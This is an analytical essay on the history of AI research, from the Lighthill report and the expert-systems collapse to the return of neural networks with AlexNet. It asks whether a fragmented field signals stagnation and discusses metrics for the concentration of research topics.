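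Research continued in Canada, France and Germany, and by the 1980s there was a wide variety of systems, for more languages and different customers. The history of one of them, Systran, counts against the view that this line of work was a dead end. Systran grew out of a prototype that was probably among the four ALPAC had used as bad examples (it rendered "mice" as "meeth"), yet the US Air Force began using Systran in 1970, four years after the report.

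### The Lighthill report

The British episode comes closest to the sceptical argument. The Science Research Council, the main funder of university science in Britain, asked the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill to survey AI as an outsider. He spent about two months on it. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, he divides the field into three categories:

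- A, advanced automation, which builds machines to replace people at particular tasks, such as reading print or translating;
- B, the "bridge", which builds robots and programs that mimic human abilities, usually in a small setting such as a chessboard or a table of blocks;
- C, which uses computers to model the central nervous system of people and animals.

Researchers in B hoped to supply ideas to both A and C, and Lighthill thought that only their work could make AI a single field.

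Lighthill thought A and C had made respectable if disappointing progress and B had largely failed. He blamed the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of steps a program must take. With ten choices at each step, there are a million paths after six steps and a trillion after twelve. Programmers got around this by building in human knowledge of a particular problem, but then the program worked only on that problem. Lighthill wrote that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever". He predicted that over the next 25 years the field would undergo something close to "fission", with A joining engineering, C joining psychology and neurobiology, and B losing prestige and then money.

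Lighthill predicted that the field would split because general methods had failed, whereas the sceptics treat division as evidence that the field lacks progress. He also expected the split to be beneficial, because he thought automation researchers would learn more from control engineers than from people building robots.

The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied in the same volume that B should stand for "basic" research. He argued that B had its own aim, finding the general principles behind intelligent behaviour, and that ideas had mostly flowed from it to the other two categories. His best example was programming languages for handling lists of symbols, which Lighthill conceded had proved invaluable. If Sutherland was right, the field was less fragmented than it looked, since people in A and C were using results from B. John McCarthy objected to the categories themselves. He wrote that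 anyone who took them seriously would find that "most AI researchers lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately". But Agar (2020) found in *What is science for?* that Lighthill's map closely resembles one drawn several years earlier by Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh. Michie drew a dumbbell with a question mark on the bar joining its two ends.

Lighthill's technical judgement was fairly sound for its time. He was unconvinced by SHRDLU, a program that answered questions about toy blocks, and its author later said that its famous dialogue had been carefully scripted. Lighthill was less accurate about handwriting recognition, which he said appeared to be completely out of reach.

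Lighthill's argument about unity probably did not decide the funding. Agar shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls it "quite a strong steer". The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a column for Communications of the ACM, writing that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Edinburgh had also been pressing for an American computer. The field's disunity may have been a reason for the cuts or just a respectable way to explain them.

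Britain had only two main AI groups, at Edinburgh and Sussex, so one hostile report could do a lot of damage. The academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, though some research continued. It is unclear whether that research became more varied. Lighthill, who was not a neutral judge of his own report, claimed in 1982 that it had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish.

### The limits on military funding

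American AI depended heavily on the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the Department of Defense. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford, and it awarded the money without formal competition. The founders of the leading laboratories all favoured symbolic methods. AI therefore relied mainly on a few sponsors, a few laboratories and one general approach.

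Congress restricted military research funding for reasons that had little to do with AI. During the Vietnam War, many people thought the military had too much influence over universities. *Department of Defense R&D in the University* records that the Mansfield Amendment, part of the defence act for fiscal year 1970, required research to have "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". Haigh dates the explicit ban on ARPA funding non-military work to a 1973 law. ARPA became DARPA, with a D for "Defense", and its director George Heilmeier took a narrower view than his predecessors of what was useful to the armed services, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot’s Associate, and Battle Management*.

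*AI evolution*, in Technology's Stories, gives a less flattering explanation, which is that the cuts came after AI's pioneers had made promises they could not keep. Herbert Simon, for example, had declared in 1960 that machines would be technically able to do any human job in an organisation in "much less than 25 years". The two explanations fit together quite well, since the law made ARPA's managers ask what AI was for, and the researchers' record made that question hard to answer.

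After the disappointment, DARPA divided its AI work more. It backed away from complete robots and funded separate problems such as speech and image understanding. This divided the work by topic, while symbolic methods remained dominant.

### Whether the 1970s were a winter at all

Wikipedia's *AI winter* gives the usual account of two winters, in 1974–80 and 1987–93, and many researchers tell a similar story. Haigh argues that the first winter never happened, at least not across the field.

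Haigh's main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within a society for computer scientists, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and about 3,500 by mid-1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by the end of that period one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books during the 1970s. Haigh accepts that the elite laboratories may have suffered when DARPA money was no longer easy to get. Their researchers and graduates were also the people most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs, which could explain why AI researchers remember a winter.

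These membership figures are good evidence against a general loss of interest in AI. They don't measure funding, though, and thousands of people could join a society while a few large laboratories lost most of their grants. They are weak evidence about Britain. They should also be compared with the growth of computing. In his later column *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh notes that American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later. The number of degrees grew by about 20% a year, and SIGART grew by about 21% a year between 1969 and 1978. AI grew relative to the rest of the ACM, but it may only have grown as fast as the number of young people entering computing.

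If a winter requires both funding and belief to fall, Britain had one in the 1970s, and perhaps a few American laboratories did too. Given Haigh's figures, the word is hard to apply to the whole field. Membership growth doesn't measure progress any better than funding does, because a field can attract people for years without getting much closer to its goal.

### The expert-systems boom

The medical program built from doctors' if-then rules was an early expert system. Such a system consists of rules and an inference engine, the program that applies them to a particular case. For example, a system for assembling computer orders might have the rules "if the order includes a disk drive, add a controller" and "if there is a controller but no room for it, add a second cabinet." In forward chaining, the engine starts from the facts and applies whichever rules fit, so a disk drive can lead to a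 controller and then to a cabinet. In backward chaining, it starts from a possible conclusion, such as a particular infection, and looks for facts that would support it.

"Knowledge engineers" interviewed specialists, drafted rules and ran them on test cases. When the system made a mistake, they traced it back through the chain of rules and asked the specialist what to change. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor most associated with the approach, claimed that a system with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional.

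The best-known success was XCON, which turned customers' orders for computers from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) into plans for building them. It began with 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Investment in expert systems reached about $1 billion in 1985, according to *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026). Governments invested too, Japan through its Fifth Generation Project and the United States through DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which began in 1983 and included a self-driving military vehicle.

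But expert systems were brittle, meaning they became unreliable at or beyond the edge of what their rules covered. If a customer ordered a device that no rule mentioned, a system like XCON lacked the general knowledge of computers needed to detect a problem. Expert systems also handled uncertain information badly and could not learn, so every new product meant more work for the people who wrote the rules. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. At a generous $100,000 each, they would have cost about $6 million a year, which DEC could afford if its savings were real. Haigh writes that few other companies could afford this, especially since a shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages.

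Some systems also solved the wrong problem. Senator points out that diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's job, so automating it did not help doctors much. Some companies sold expert-system "shells", which were inference engines without rules, but customers needed the rules, which were the expensive part. Companies that made computers for AI programs lost their market when general-purpose machines became cheaper and good enough to run those programs.

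Some researchers saw the collapse coming. At a 1984 AI conference, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the self-driving vehicles failed, Japan gave up, the new companies went bankrupt and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. He said some people were calling this the "AI Winter". DARPA abandoned its land vehicle at the end of 1987 and later shifted its computing research towards numerical work. But the speech recognition research it had funded was progressing well, and the vehicle research it had funded at Carnegie Mellon became a foundation for later work.

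There is better evidence for this slump than for the earlier one. Haigh reports that by 2010 books referred to artificial intelligence less than a third as often as they had at the peak, and that references to expert systems fell even faster as the industry collapsed. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, the ACM's highest honour, from 1995 through 2010. The word counts could exaggerate the fall, because researchers who avoided the term "AI" may have continued much the same work. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. But the industry's collapse and the long gap in Turing Awards would be odd if nothing serious had happened.

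### Concentration before the collapse

Before the collapse of the 1980s, AI research was more concentrated than scattered. The major textbooks taught only symbolic methods. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed neural networks in two sentences, and Patrick Winston's did not mention them. By the late 1980s, books referred to "expert systems" as often as to "artificial intelligence".

But research was less uniform than the market. Senator found only eight paper titles that mentioned experts or expert systems at the 1980 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and nine at the 1982 conference, though other papers used the same techniques. Even in 1989, at a new conference for AI applications already in use, just six of the 30 titles contained "expert" and six contained "knowledge". Titles are a crude guide to methods, but not every researcher in the 1980s was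 writing rules for companies' expert systems.

AI methods did become more varied after the collapse. By 1990, case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one, was popular, and statistical learning was starting to be used outside laboratories. Some of this was a direct response to the problems with expert systems, since a system that learns from data does not need someone to write all its rules. Expert systems didn't vanish, and database companies such as Oracle built rule processing into their products.

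In the 1980s, AI research concentrated on one oversold method before the funding collapse and became more varied after it. Machine translation fits this pattern loosely, since the variety took a long time to appear. Neither episode of the early 1970s fits well. In Britain the complaint was that the field had too little unity, and in the United States symbolic AI was still dominant after the cuts.

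Even where the pattern holds, it isn't clear that concentration on one method causes the damage. When a method looks promising, it attracts researchers and exaggerated claims, and the claims alone might cause a collapse. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which also began with bold ideas, university prototypes and new companies selling software. Settling on one approach did not harm relational databases, which became standard because businesses could use them without hiring a team of specialists.

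There are also far too few cases to draw a conclusion. Suppose that AI had been concentrated on one method for two-thirds of its history and that collapses happened at random. All three collapses would still fall in concentrated periods about 30% of the time, since (2/3)³ ≈ 0.30. The two episodes of the early 1970s overlap, so they may not count as separate cases. Looking only at collapses also leaves out the good years, such as the 1960s, when ARPA freely funded a few laboratories that used similar methods.

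Dependence on a few sponsors who expected practical results is a more consistent warning sign of funding collapse than fragmentation. Haigh attributes AI's early vulnerability to its small number of laboratories, its need for expensive computers and its failure to produce anything that would attract other sponsors. A field can have these weaknesses however many methods its researchers use.

### The comparison with language models

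Senator compared the expert-systems boom with the current one at AAAI's 2026 conference. He treats LLMs as another way of capturing knowledge, and he worries that researchers are again letting excitement get ahead of careful analysis. The new concentration is greater by his measure. The number of AAAI conference paper titles mentioning large language models rose from one in 2022 to two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025.

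Senator describes three ways a boom can end. In disillusionment, the technology does not meet inflated expectations, funding dries up and researchers stop using the term "AI", as happened with expert systems. In realism, the boom fades slowly while people learn what the technology is good for, and it becomes one part of larger systems. In explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did. He thinks and hopes that realism is the most likely, but does not rule out explosion.

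He also concedes that the two booms differ greatly. LLMs learn from internet text, so nobody has to interview specialists and write down what they know. The knowledge they acquire is extensive, but it can be inaccurate and is very hard for people to inspect. In the 1980s, manufacturers made specialised AI hardware in small amounts and sold it mainly to research laboratories, whereas some of the world's richest companies now make AI chips. Investment is also vastly larger now, which might make a collapse less likely or just more expensive.

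The first of these differences matters most, because the cost of writing and maintaining rules was central to why expert systems failed. LLMs avoid much of that cost, and a single model can work in many fields. Like expert systems, though, they lack continual learning. Senator deliberately leaves aside whether LLMs can reason or will lead to AGI, and he wrote soon after the release of GPT-5, before GPT-6. His comparison therefore helps explain how booms end, but it doesn't show whether LLMs have the kind of technical limits that ended the last one. If they do, the experience of the 1980s suggests the danger is that too many people have bet on the same method.

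## The divided field of 1990 to 2011 and the return of neural networks

After the expert-systems industry collapsed, AI researchers spread out over many methods, and several of the best-known people in the field said this was keeping them from building an intelligent machine. They came close to making the sceptical argument. In 2012 a neural network won an image-recognition competition by a wide margin, and today's LLMs are neural networks too. Because we know what followed them, the years from 1990 to 2011 are the closest thing to a historical test of the argument, although they are only one case.

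### An early warning about psychology

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, made an early version of the complaint about psychology in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (1973), his comments on the papers at a symposium of experimental psychologists. Newell thought the papers were excellent but could not see how they would add up. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying and 24 either-or questions they hoped to settle, such as nature versus nurture. In the game of twenty questions, each answer narrows the possibilities, but psychologists never seemed to get their answers. For example, people who hear two series of items at once, one in each ear, find it easier to report all the items from one ear and then the other than to report them in pairs. Researchers had written hundreds of papers about this over eighteen years and were still proposing new explanations.

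Newell gave two reasons. People can do the same task in different ways, so a researcher who doesn't know which method the subjects used can always think of another explanation. Researchers also took a rough conclusion from each earlier paper and didn't use most of its detail.

Newell did not think AI had this problem. He wrote that it had "the ingredients of accumulation", because people kept writing programs that did everything the earlier ones did and more. One of his examples was SHRDLU, whose methods never scaled up, so he was probably too generous to his own field. But his standard is a good one, because it depends on whether later work uses earlier results, regardless of how many topics researchers work on.

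Newell suggested three remedies. Psychologists could build complete models of how people do a task, study one complicated task such as chess from every side, or write a single program that does many different tasks. Newell mostly chose the third. He worked until his death in 1992 on Soar, a general problem-solving system that he presented as a unified theory of the mind, according to Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015).

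### The complaints about AI

By the early 1990s people were saying similar things about AI. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had given up on internal models, complained in 1991 of "a retreat into specialized subproblems". Some of his colleagues thought the pieces would eventually fit together. Brooks replied that nobody yet understood human intelligence well enough to divide it into the right parts, in a passage that the retrospective *Intelligence without Representation* quotes. If he was right, even perfect solutions to the subproblems might not fit together.

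Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, made this complaint repeatedly. In a 1993 interview, recounted in Scientific American's *The Many Minds of Marvin Minsky (R.I.P.)*, he said researchers were "defining smaller and smaller subspecialties" and blamed their wish to reduce the brain to simple formulae, as physicists might. In a 2003 speech at Boston University, he said AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s". A year later, in *The St Thomas Common Sense Symposium*, Minsky, Singh and Sloman wrote that most researchers had given up on common sense in machines and had each developed a special technique that handled one class of problem well but almost everything else poorly.

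In notes for an April 2008 talk, *2001 is Past, but where is Hal?*, Minsky put the turning point at about 1980 and criticized each specialty. He wrote that rule-based systems did not scale up, formal logic was too rigid for analogies, statistical methods produced poor abstractions, and neural networks could not support reflective thought. He added that no program could tell a dog from a cat.

Ronald Brachman warned about the same trend in his presidential address to the AAAI, *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts* (Brachman, 2006). He said that a field that had been unified 25 years earlier was now commonly seen as a loose set of specialties with little communication between them. He worried that nobody would study how the parts of an intelligent system work together. A vision program and a planning program may not be intelligent separately, so if intelligence comes from their interaction,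 specialists in each could succeed and still miss it.

These critics agreed that the field was scattered, but Minsky objected to researchers who each trusted a single method, while Brachman worried mainly about a split by topic. A group that used one method for everything would therefore satisfy Brachman more easily than Minsky.

Their memory of a unified past is also doubtful. Brachman's 25 years go back to about 1981. Two years later, Roger Schank, who led AI research at Yale, wrote in *The Current State Of AI* that the field had always been somewhat fragmented. He blamed laboratories that kept their own best students, so that theories from one place had little to do with theories from another. The laboratories did not even agree on which topics mattered.

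AI's limited unity came partly from keeping people out. Mackworth (2005), in *The Coevolution of AI and AAAI*, admits that AI researchers had established their paradigm by "vigorously attacking and excluding" rivals, including neural networks and even probability theory, the two approaches that later did best. In 1980 the field would have looked fairly coherent, but only because the researchers who disagreed with it were working under other names.

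### Why the field split

Sloman (2006), in *How to Put the Pieces of AI Together Again*, gives the most complete explanation of the split, which he dates from the 1970s. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, describes several causes:

1. The number of researchers grew, and they found that many problems contained hard problems of their own, so people worked on narrower questions.
2. Keeping up with one area took all of a researcher's time. People formed communities with their own methods, conferences and journals.
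3. Most newcomers had a degree in another subject and had to learn AI quickly. Often they read only what their supervisor had read.
4. AI's extravagant predictions failed. Researchers repeatedly blamed the tools or the way their programs represented knowledge, and waves of fashion followed, including neural networks, evolutionary computation and robots that simply react to their surroundings. Each wave left another faction that knew little about the others.

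Only the failed predictions are clearly a sign of trouble. The other causes would also be present in a field that was doing well, since success attracts newcomers and reveals new problems. Medicine has specialists who can't follow each other's journals, but few people would conclude that medicine has stopped advancing. Sloman's account therefore supports the idea that advancing fields could be scattered about as often as stagnant ones.

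His first cause fits the 1970s better than the 1990s. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, Thomas Haigh reports that combined attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. By the time attendance had fully recovered in the early 2010s, researchers were divided among about a dozen specialised conferences, whereas two general ones had once dominated. Growing numbers cannot explain why the field kept splitting while its meetings shrank. Haigh attributes the split to a loss of faith in the old approaches, which left room for new ones.

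### What the separate groups achieved

Brooks wanted to start with simple but complete creatures. Earlier robots such as Shakey built a model of their surroundings, used it to plan a course of action, and then tried to carry out the plan. Insects have tiny brains and still move fluently, so Brooks argued that robots should react to the world directly. By the early 2000s iRobot, a company he founded with his students, had sold millions of robotic vacuum cleaners. They were useful, but nobody has shown a path from them to human-level intelligence. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, accepted the aim of building complete agents in real environments but denied that the agents needed bodies. Operating systems and databases are real environments too, and experiments in them cost much less.

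Other researchers took ideas from evolution. Genetic algorithms, for example, recombine parts of the better solutions. Haigh points out that the biological vocabulary made this sound more exciting than it was, since the program improved its answers step by step in a fairly standard way. Artificial life was more ambitious. In the early 1990s the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, in which self-copying programs mutated and competed for memory and processor time. In 1996 the philosopher Andy Clark presented artificial life, broadly defined, as one of the three main approaches to AI, along with symbolic methods and neural networks. Artificial life later faded as a discipline, though biologists still simulate living processes.

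Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks lasted longer. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Suppose the chance of a burglary on a given night is 1 in 1,000, and an alarm sounds in 95% of burglaries and on 1% of other nights. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a burglary rises to about 9%. If the owner learns that there was also an earthquake, which alone would set off the alarm half the time, the chance drops to about 0.2%. With a rule such as "if the alarm sounds, suspect a burglar", the conclusion would stay the same after news of the earthquake unless someone wrote another rule.

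Pearl, who won the Turing Award for 2011, published his main book on the subject in 1988. Haigh quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that within a few years leading researchers from both the logical and the neural-network camps had adopted a probabilistic approach. AI researchers were dividing among more conferences, but many of them were also starting to use the same mathematics, which a count of conferences would not have shown.

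Speech recognition is the clearest case of a neglected approach winning. In 1977 the computational linguist Yorick Wilks observed that nearly all AI language programs emphasised knowledge. On this view, a program needs the knowledge that fruit flies exist to parse "Fruit flies like a banana". Fred Jelinek's group at IBM instead counted words. A program that has counted word sequences in a lot of English text will rate "to" as more likely than "two" after "I want", without any information about what either word means.

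The group needed a great deal of text, and most of it came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had digitized while fighting antitrust cases. By 1984 its system could transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. By about 1992 statistical methods were mainstream in language processing, and by the end of the decade people could buy usable dictation software for a home computer.

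IBM did not regard any of this as AI, and anyone who looked for progress only at AI conferences in the 1980s would have missed one of the field's most important advances.

### How neural networks lost their place

Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. During training, the machine adjusted its weights until its outputs fitted the examples. Rosenblatt was at first as prominent as the people now remembered as the field's founders. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which showed that a network with one layer of adjustable weights can recognise only a limited range of patterns.

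The standard illustration has two inputs, each either on (1) or off (0), and a unit that should fire when exactly one of them is on. The unit multiplies the inputs by weights w₁ and w₂ and fires if the sum is greater than a threshold t. It has to satisfy four conditions:

- with both inputs off, 0 ≤ t;
- with only the first on, w₁ > t;
- with only the second on, w₂ > t;
- with both on, w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

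Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ is greater than t, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so training cannot find any that do.

A second layer solves the problem. One hidden unit can fire when at least one input is on, another when both are, and the output unit can fire when the first hidden unit fires and the second doesn't. But in the 1960s researchers had no good general way to train the hidden units.

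People have often blamed the book for turning researchers away from neural networks for years. MIT Technology Review's *What Marvin Minsky Still Means for AI* (2016) calls the picture "a little more complicated", since the book identified real problems that researchers had to solve. Other factors also contributed. Rosenblatt was dead by the mid-1970s. By then Newell and his colleague Herbert Simon had persuaded most of the field that minds and computers both work by processing symbols, and neural networks dropped out of the AI textbooks.

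Neural networks survived because AI departments did not control the whole subject. Many people who worked on pattern recognition were in engineering schools and had never thought of themselves as AI researchers. Psychologists were interested in networks as models of the brain. At Manchester University in 1994, the neural-network specialists had backgrounds in electrical engineering and physics. The head of the AI group there described AI as mostly "thrashing around", with perhaps three islands of success, of which neural networks were the most recent.

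### Back-propagation

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an article in *Nature* on how to train networks with hidden layers. Their method, back-propagation, calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, starting at the output and moving back towards the input.

The smallest possible chain has one input x, one hidden unit and one output y. Suppose the first weight is 0.5 and the second is 3. An input of 2 then gives a hidden value of 2 × 0.5 = 1 and an output of 1 × 3 = 3. If the correct answer is 5, the output is 2 too low. Researchers commonly measure the error as half the square of the gap, which here is ½ × 2² = 2.

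To reduce the error, the program needs to know how it would change if each weight changed slightly. These slopes are

- for the second weight: (output − target) × hidden value = −2 × 1 = −2;
- for the first weight: (output − target) × second weight × input = −2 × 3 × 2 = −12.

The negative signs mean that raising either weight reduces the error, and the first weight has six times as much effect. If the program raises each weight by 1% of the size of its slope, the weights become 0.62 and 3.02, the output rises to about 3.74, and the error falls from 2 to about 0.79. Training repeats this step for many examples.

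Real networks also apply a curved or bent function at each hidden unit, because two layers of plain multiplication can do no more than one. The slope of that function becomes one more factor in the product. Working backwards lets the layers share most of the calculation. Testing each weight separately would require running the network again for every weight, which would be impractical with millions of them.

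Bell Labs produced the first prominent success with neural networks. From the mid-1980s its researchers trained them to read handwritten digits, using examples from the US Postal Service, which wanted to automate ZIP code reading. In 1996 NCR built the technology into cheque-reading machines. Yann LeCun, one of its developers, used convolutional networks, which search for the same small pattern at every position in an image.

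Neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s, though a few groups continued to work on them, chiefly in Toronto, New York, Montreal and Lugano. In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students spent a summer at Microsoft and within months matched a speech recogniser that a large company had developed over more than a decade. By then AI and machine-learning researchers had so little contact that in 2011, when the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine-learning specialists to join its programme committee, few were interested.

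### The 2012 ImageNet competition

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and its annual competition measured how well programs could recognise what was in them. Each team had about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. A program could make five guesses for each test image, and the organisers counted an error if all five were wrong.

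In 2012 the best conventional system had an error rate of 26.2%, about the same as the previous year's winner. AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, reached 15.3% by averaging the predictions of seven networks, and a single network had an error rate of about 18%. Some of the competing systems used specialised algorithms that teams had refined for years.

AlexNet had five convolutional layers followed by three layers in which every unit connects to every unit in the layer before. It had about 60 million adjustable weights. Each filter in the first layer covered a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. The network reused the filter's 363 weights at every position, so a larger picture did not require more of them. The early layers learned to detect simple features such as edges without anyone designing those features by hand.

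Little of this was new in principle. LeCun had used convolutional networks for two decades, and back-propagation was older still. The team added improvements, such as switching off half the units at random in some layers during training, which made it harder for the network to memorise the pictures. But the larger changes were in data and computing power. A network with 60 million weights can memorise a collection of photographs as small as those of the 1990s. The team also trained on two graphics processors, chips developed for video games. Training a network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and graphics processors are built to work out thousands of entries at once. AlexNet's training took five or six days.

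Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, calls this a "hardware lottery". In her 2020 essay of that name, she argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. One of her examples is a Google project that used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that learned to detect cats. A year later, another team did much the same with two ordinary processor cores and four graphics processors.

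Hooker's argument weakens the sceptical one, because it means that a method can fail for reasons unrelated to its merits. Researchers who judged neural networks by their results in 1995 were partly judging the computers of the time. Some other approaches from this period that look like dead ends may also have failed only because they lacked suitable machines, so the number of unproductive directions is less certain than it seems. But Hooker's argument also makes the success of neural networks weaker evidence about general intelligence. If they succeeded partly because gamers had paid for the right chips, their success doesn't prove that they were the best route to it.

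### What the critics had recommended

Most of the critics wanted researchers to build integrated systems. Brachman asked for more attention to architecture, the way the parts of a system fit together. Minsky and colleagues wanted one system with several ways to represent knowledge, make inferences and learn, so that it could change its approach when it got stuck. They were convinced that no single method would ever be best. Minsky also thought machines needed millions of pieces of everyday knowledge, such as the fact that you can pull something with a string but not push it.

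AlexNet, the breakthrough of 2012, did one narrow task with one method and had no store of common-sense knowledge or reasoning component. It came from a specialty whose limitations Minsky had listed four years earlier. A program could sort dogs by breed four years after he said that none could tell a dog from a cat. Haigh writes that attempts to encode background knowledge systematically have failed. LLMs picked up a great deal of such knowledge from text, which was not how the critics expected machines to get it.

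Integration succeeded elsewhere. Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020), in *DARPA's Impact on AI*, describe the Grand Challenge, a race in which driverless cars had to cross more than 130 miles of desert. In 2004 no car lasted half an hour, but a year later five finished. A driverless car has to perceive, plan and steer together, so this was the kind of project Brachman had asked for. The race led to Google's self-driving car project, now Waymo, and another DARPA programme produced Siri. The methods also mattered, since Sebastian Thrun, who led the winning team, credits the team's emphasis on machine learning for the win.

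Schank was closer to being right than most. He also asked for integrated systems, but he insisted above all that a program that does not learn is not an AI program. Sloman proposed that researchers agree on a sequence of detailed scenarios worth achieving, even if they disagreed about how to achieve them. The ImageNet competition was a much narrower version of the same idea. It gave people with incompatible methods a common target, and the result was hard to dismiss.

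The critics could still turn out to be right about general intelligence. Thórisson, in *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I*, considered it unlikely that researchers would achieve it by assembling isolated solutions, and progress in image classification does not refute him. In 2016 MIT Technology Review reported that many researchers, including pioneers of deep learning, were coming to share Minsky's view that neural networks alone would not be enough. Four years later Brachman and his co-authors still held that integration was the key. But the more specific expectation that the next large advance would have to come from reuniting the field proved wrong.

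### What hindsight can prove

Deep learning came out of a divided field, but its success does not show that division is healthy, nor does it vindicate artificial life or the other approaches of the time. Someone who said in 2000 that most of the current methods would lead nowhere may well have been right, but would have been wrong to conclude that the whole field was stuck.

As with Kuhn's revolutions, people chose this period as an example knowing how it ended. A fair test would list the fields that were divided in 1990, regardless of what happened later, and count how many had made a major advance by 2010. A single success can refute the claim that divided fields never advance, but it can't show how often they do.

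Sceptics can also point out that AI was not close to general intelligence in 1990. That conclusion remained correct for decades, even if the spread of methods was a poor reason for it. The 2012 result came 26 years after the *Nature* article on back-propagation, so a forecast that allowed no time for such delays would have been too optimistic.

It is harder to say whether the division helped. Research on neural networks survived the 1970s and 1980s because engineers and psychologists didn't need the approval of AI departments, and it might have died out in a field with one set of conferences and judges. But a less dogmatic field might never have pushed it out, and more people would have worked on training hidden layers. Even so, the breakthrough might not have come much earlier, because so much depended on data and graphics processors.

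The division of the field made the return of neural networks harder to foresee. By 2010, machines were reading cheques with neural networks, and Hinton's students had taken a few months to match a leading speech recogniser. People who followed those results had good reason to expect more, but many AI researchers went to different conferences.

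## What counts of papers show about concentration and spread

Minsky, Brachman and the other critics of a divided field judged mostly from experience. Researchers can now measure the division from the field's many papers. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted 2,445 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2017 and about 19,800 in 2025. NeurIPS, the largest of the five, accepted fewer than 100 papers in 1987, according to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026).

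A field that grows eightfold in eight years will almost certainly cover more topics, so a longer list of topics is poor evidence of fragmentation. Better evidence would come from how evenly researchers are spread over the topics and whether people working on one topic use results from the others.

### From abstracts to topics

Most of these studies use a topic model, a program that looks for groups of words that tend to appear in the same abstracts. Someone then reads the most typical words in each group and names the topic. If an abstract describes a neural network that finds tumours in brain scans, the model might assign it 50% to medical imaging, 40% to convolutional networks and 10% to classification. Averaging these percentages over all the papers in a year gives each topic's share.

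The tumour paper has an application, a method and a task, and the model treats all three as topics. A rise in concentration could therefore mean that more researchers use the same method, or just that more of them work on images, so these measurements are only a rough test of step 1 of the sceptical argument.

Once the topics have shares, there are several ways to describe how unequal they are.

- The Gini coefficient is 0 when all topics are the same size and approaches 1 when one topic has nearly everything.
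- Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is a topic's share. It is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed, on average, to find out the topic of a randomly chosen paper.
- The sum of the squared shares, Σ p², is the chance that two randomly chosen papers have the same topic. One divided by this sum is the effective number of topics.

These measures can disagree badly. A field might start with ten topics of 100 papers each and some years later have 40 topics, one with 5,000 papers and 39 with 100 each. The large topic then has a share of 5,000/8,900 ≈ 0.562, and each small one has about 0.0112. The sum of the squared shares is 0.562² + 39 × 0.0112² ≈ 0.32. The number of topics has quadrupled, but the inverse of that sum has fallen from 10 to about 3.1.

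| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of topics | 10 | 40 |
| Effective number of topics | 10 | 3.1 |
| Entropy | 3.32 bits | 3.31 bits |
| Number of equal topics with that entropy | 10 | 9.9 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.54 |

Depending on the measure, a researcher could honestly report that this field's diversity had quadrupled, hardly changed or fallen by two-thirds. Squaring each topic's share makes the largest topic dominate the result, while entropy gives more weight to the many small topics.

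All of the measures except the plain count also ignore the field's growth. The original topics may not have lost any papers, and the 39 small topics together have almost four times as many papers as the whole field had before. In Kitcher's model, a method's chance of success depends on how many people work on it, so the smaller topics' chances are no lower.

### When the field became more concentrated

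Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, analysed 494,311 papers from 41 conferences and 139 journals, covering 1990 to 2021. They fitted a topic model with 150 topics and got similar results with 100 and 200. The Gini coefficient fell until about 2012, the year of AlexNet's win, and then rose. They think the growing dominance of deep learning may explain the turn.

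Over the whole period, 45 topics gained popularity, 34 lost it and 71 stayed about level. The largest topic in the early 1990s was the multilayer perceptron, an early form of neural network, although neural networks were supposedly marginal in AI at the time. This is probably because the study covers many journals outside the mainstream of AI. Within the data, journals lean towards fuzzy logic and expert systems, while conferences lean towards robotics and deep learning.

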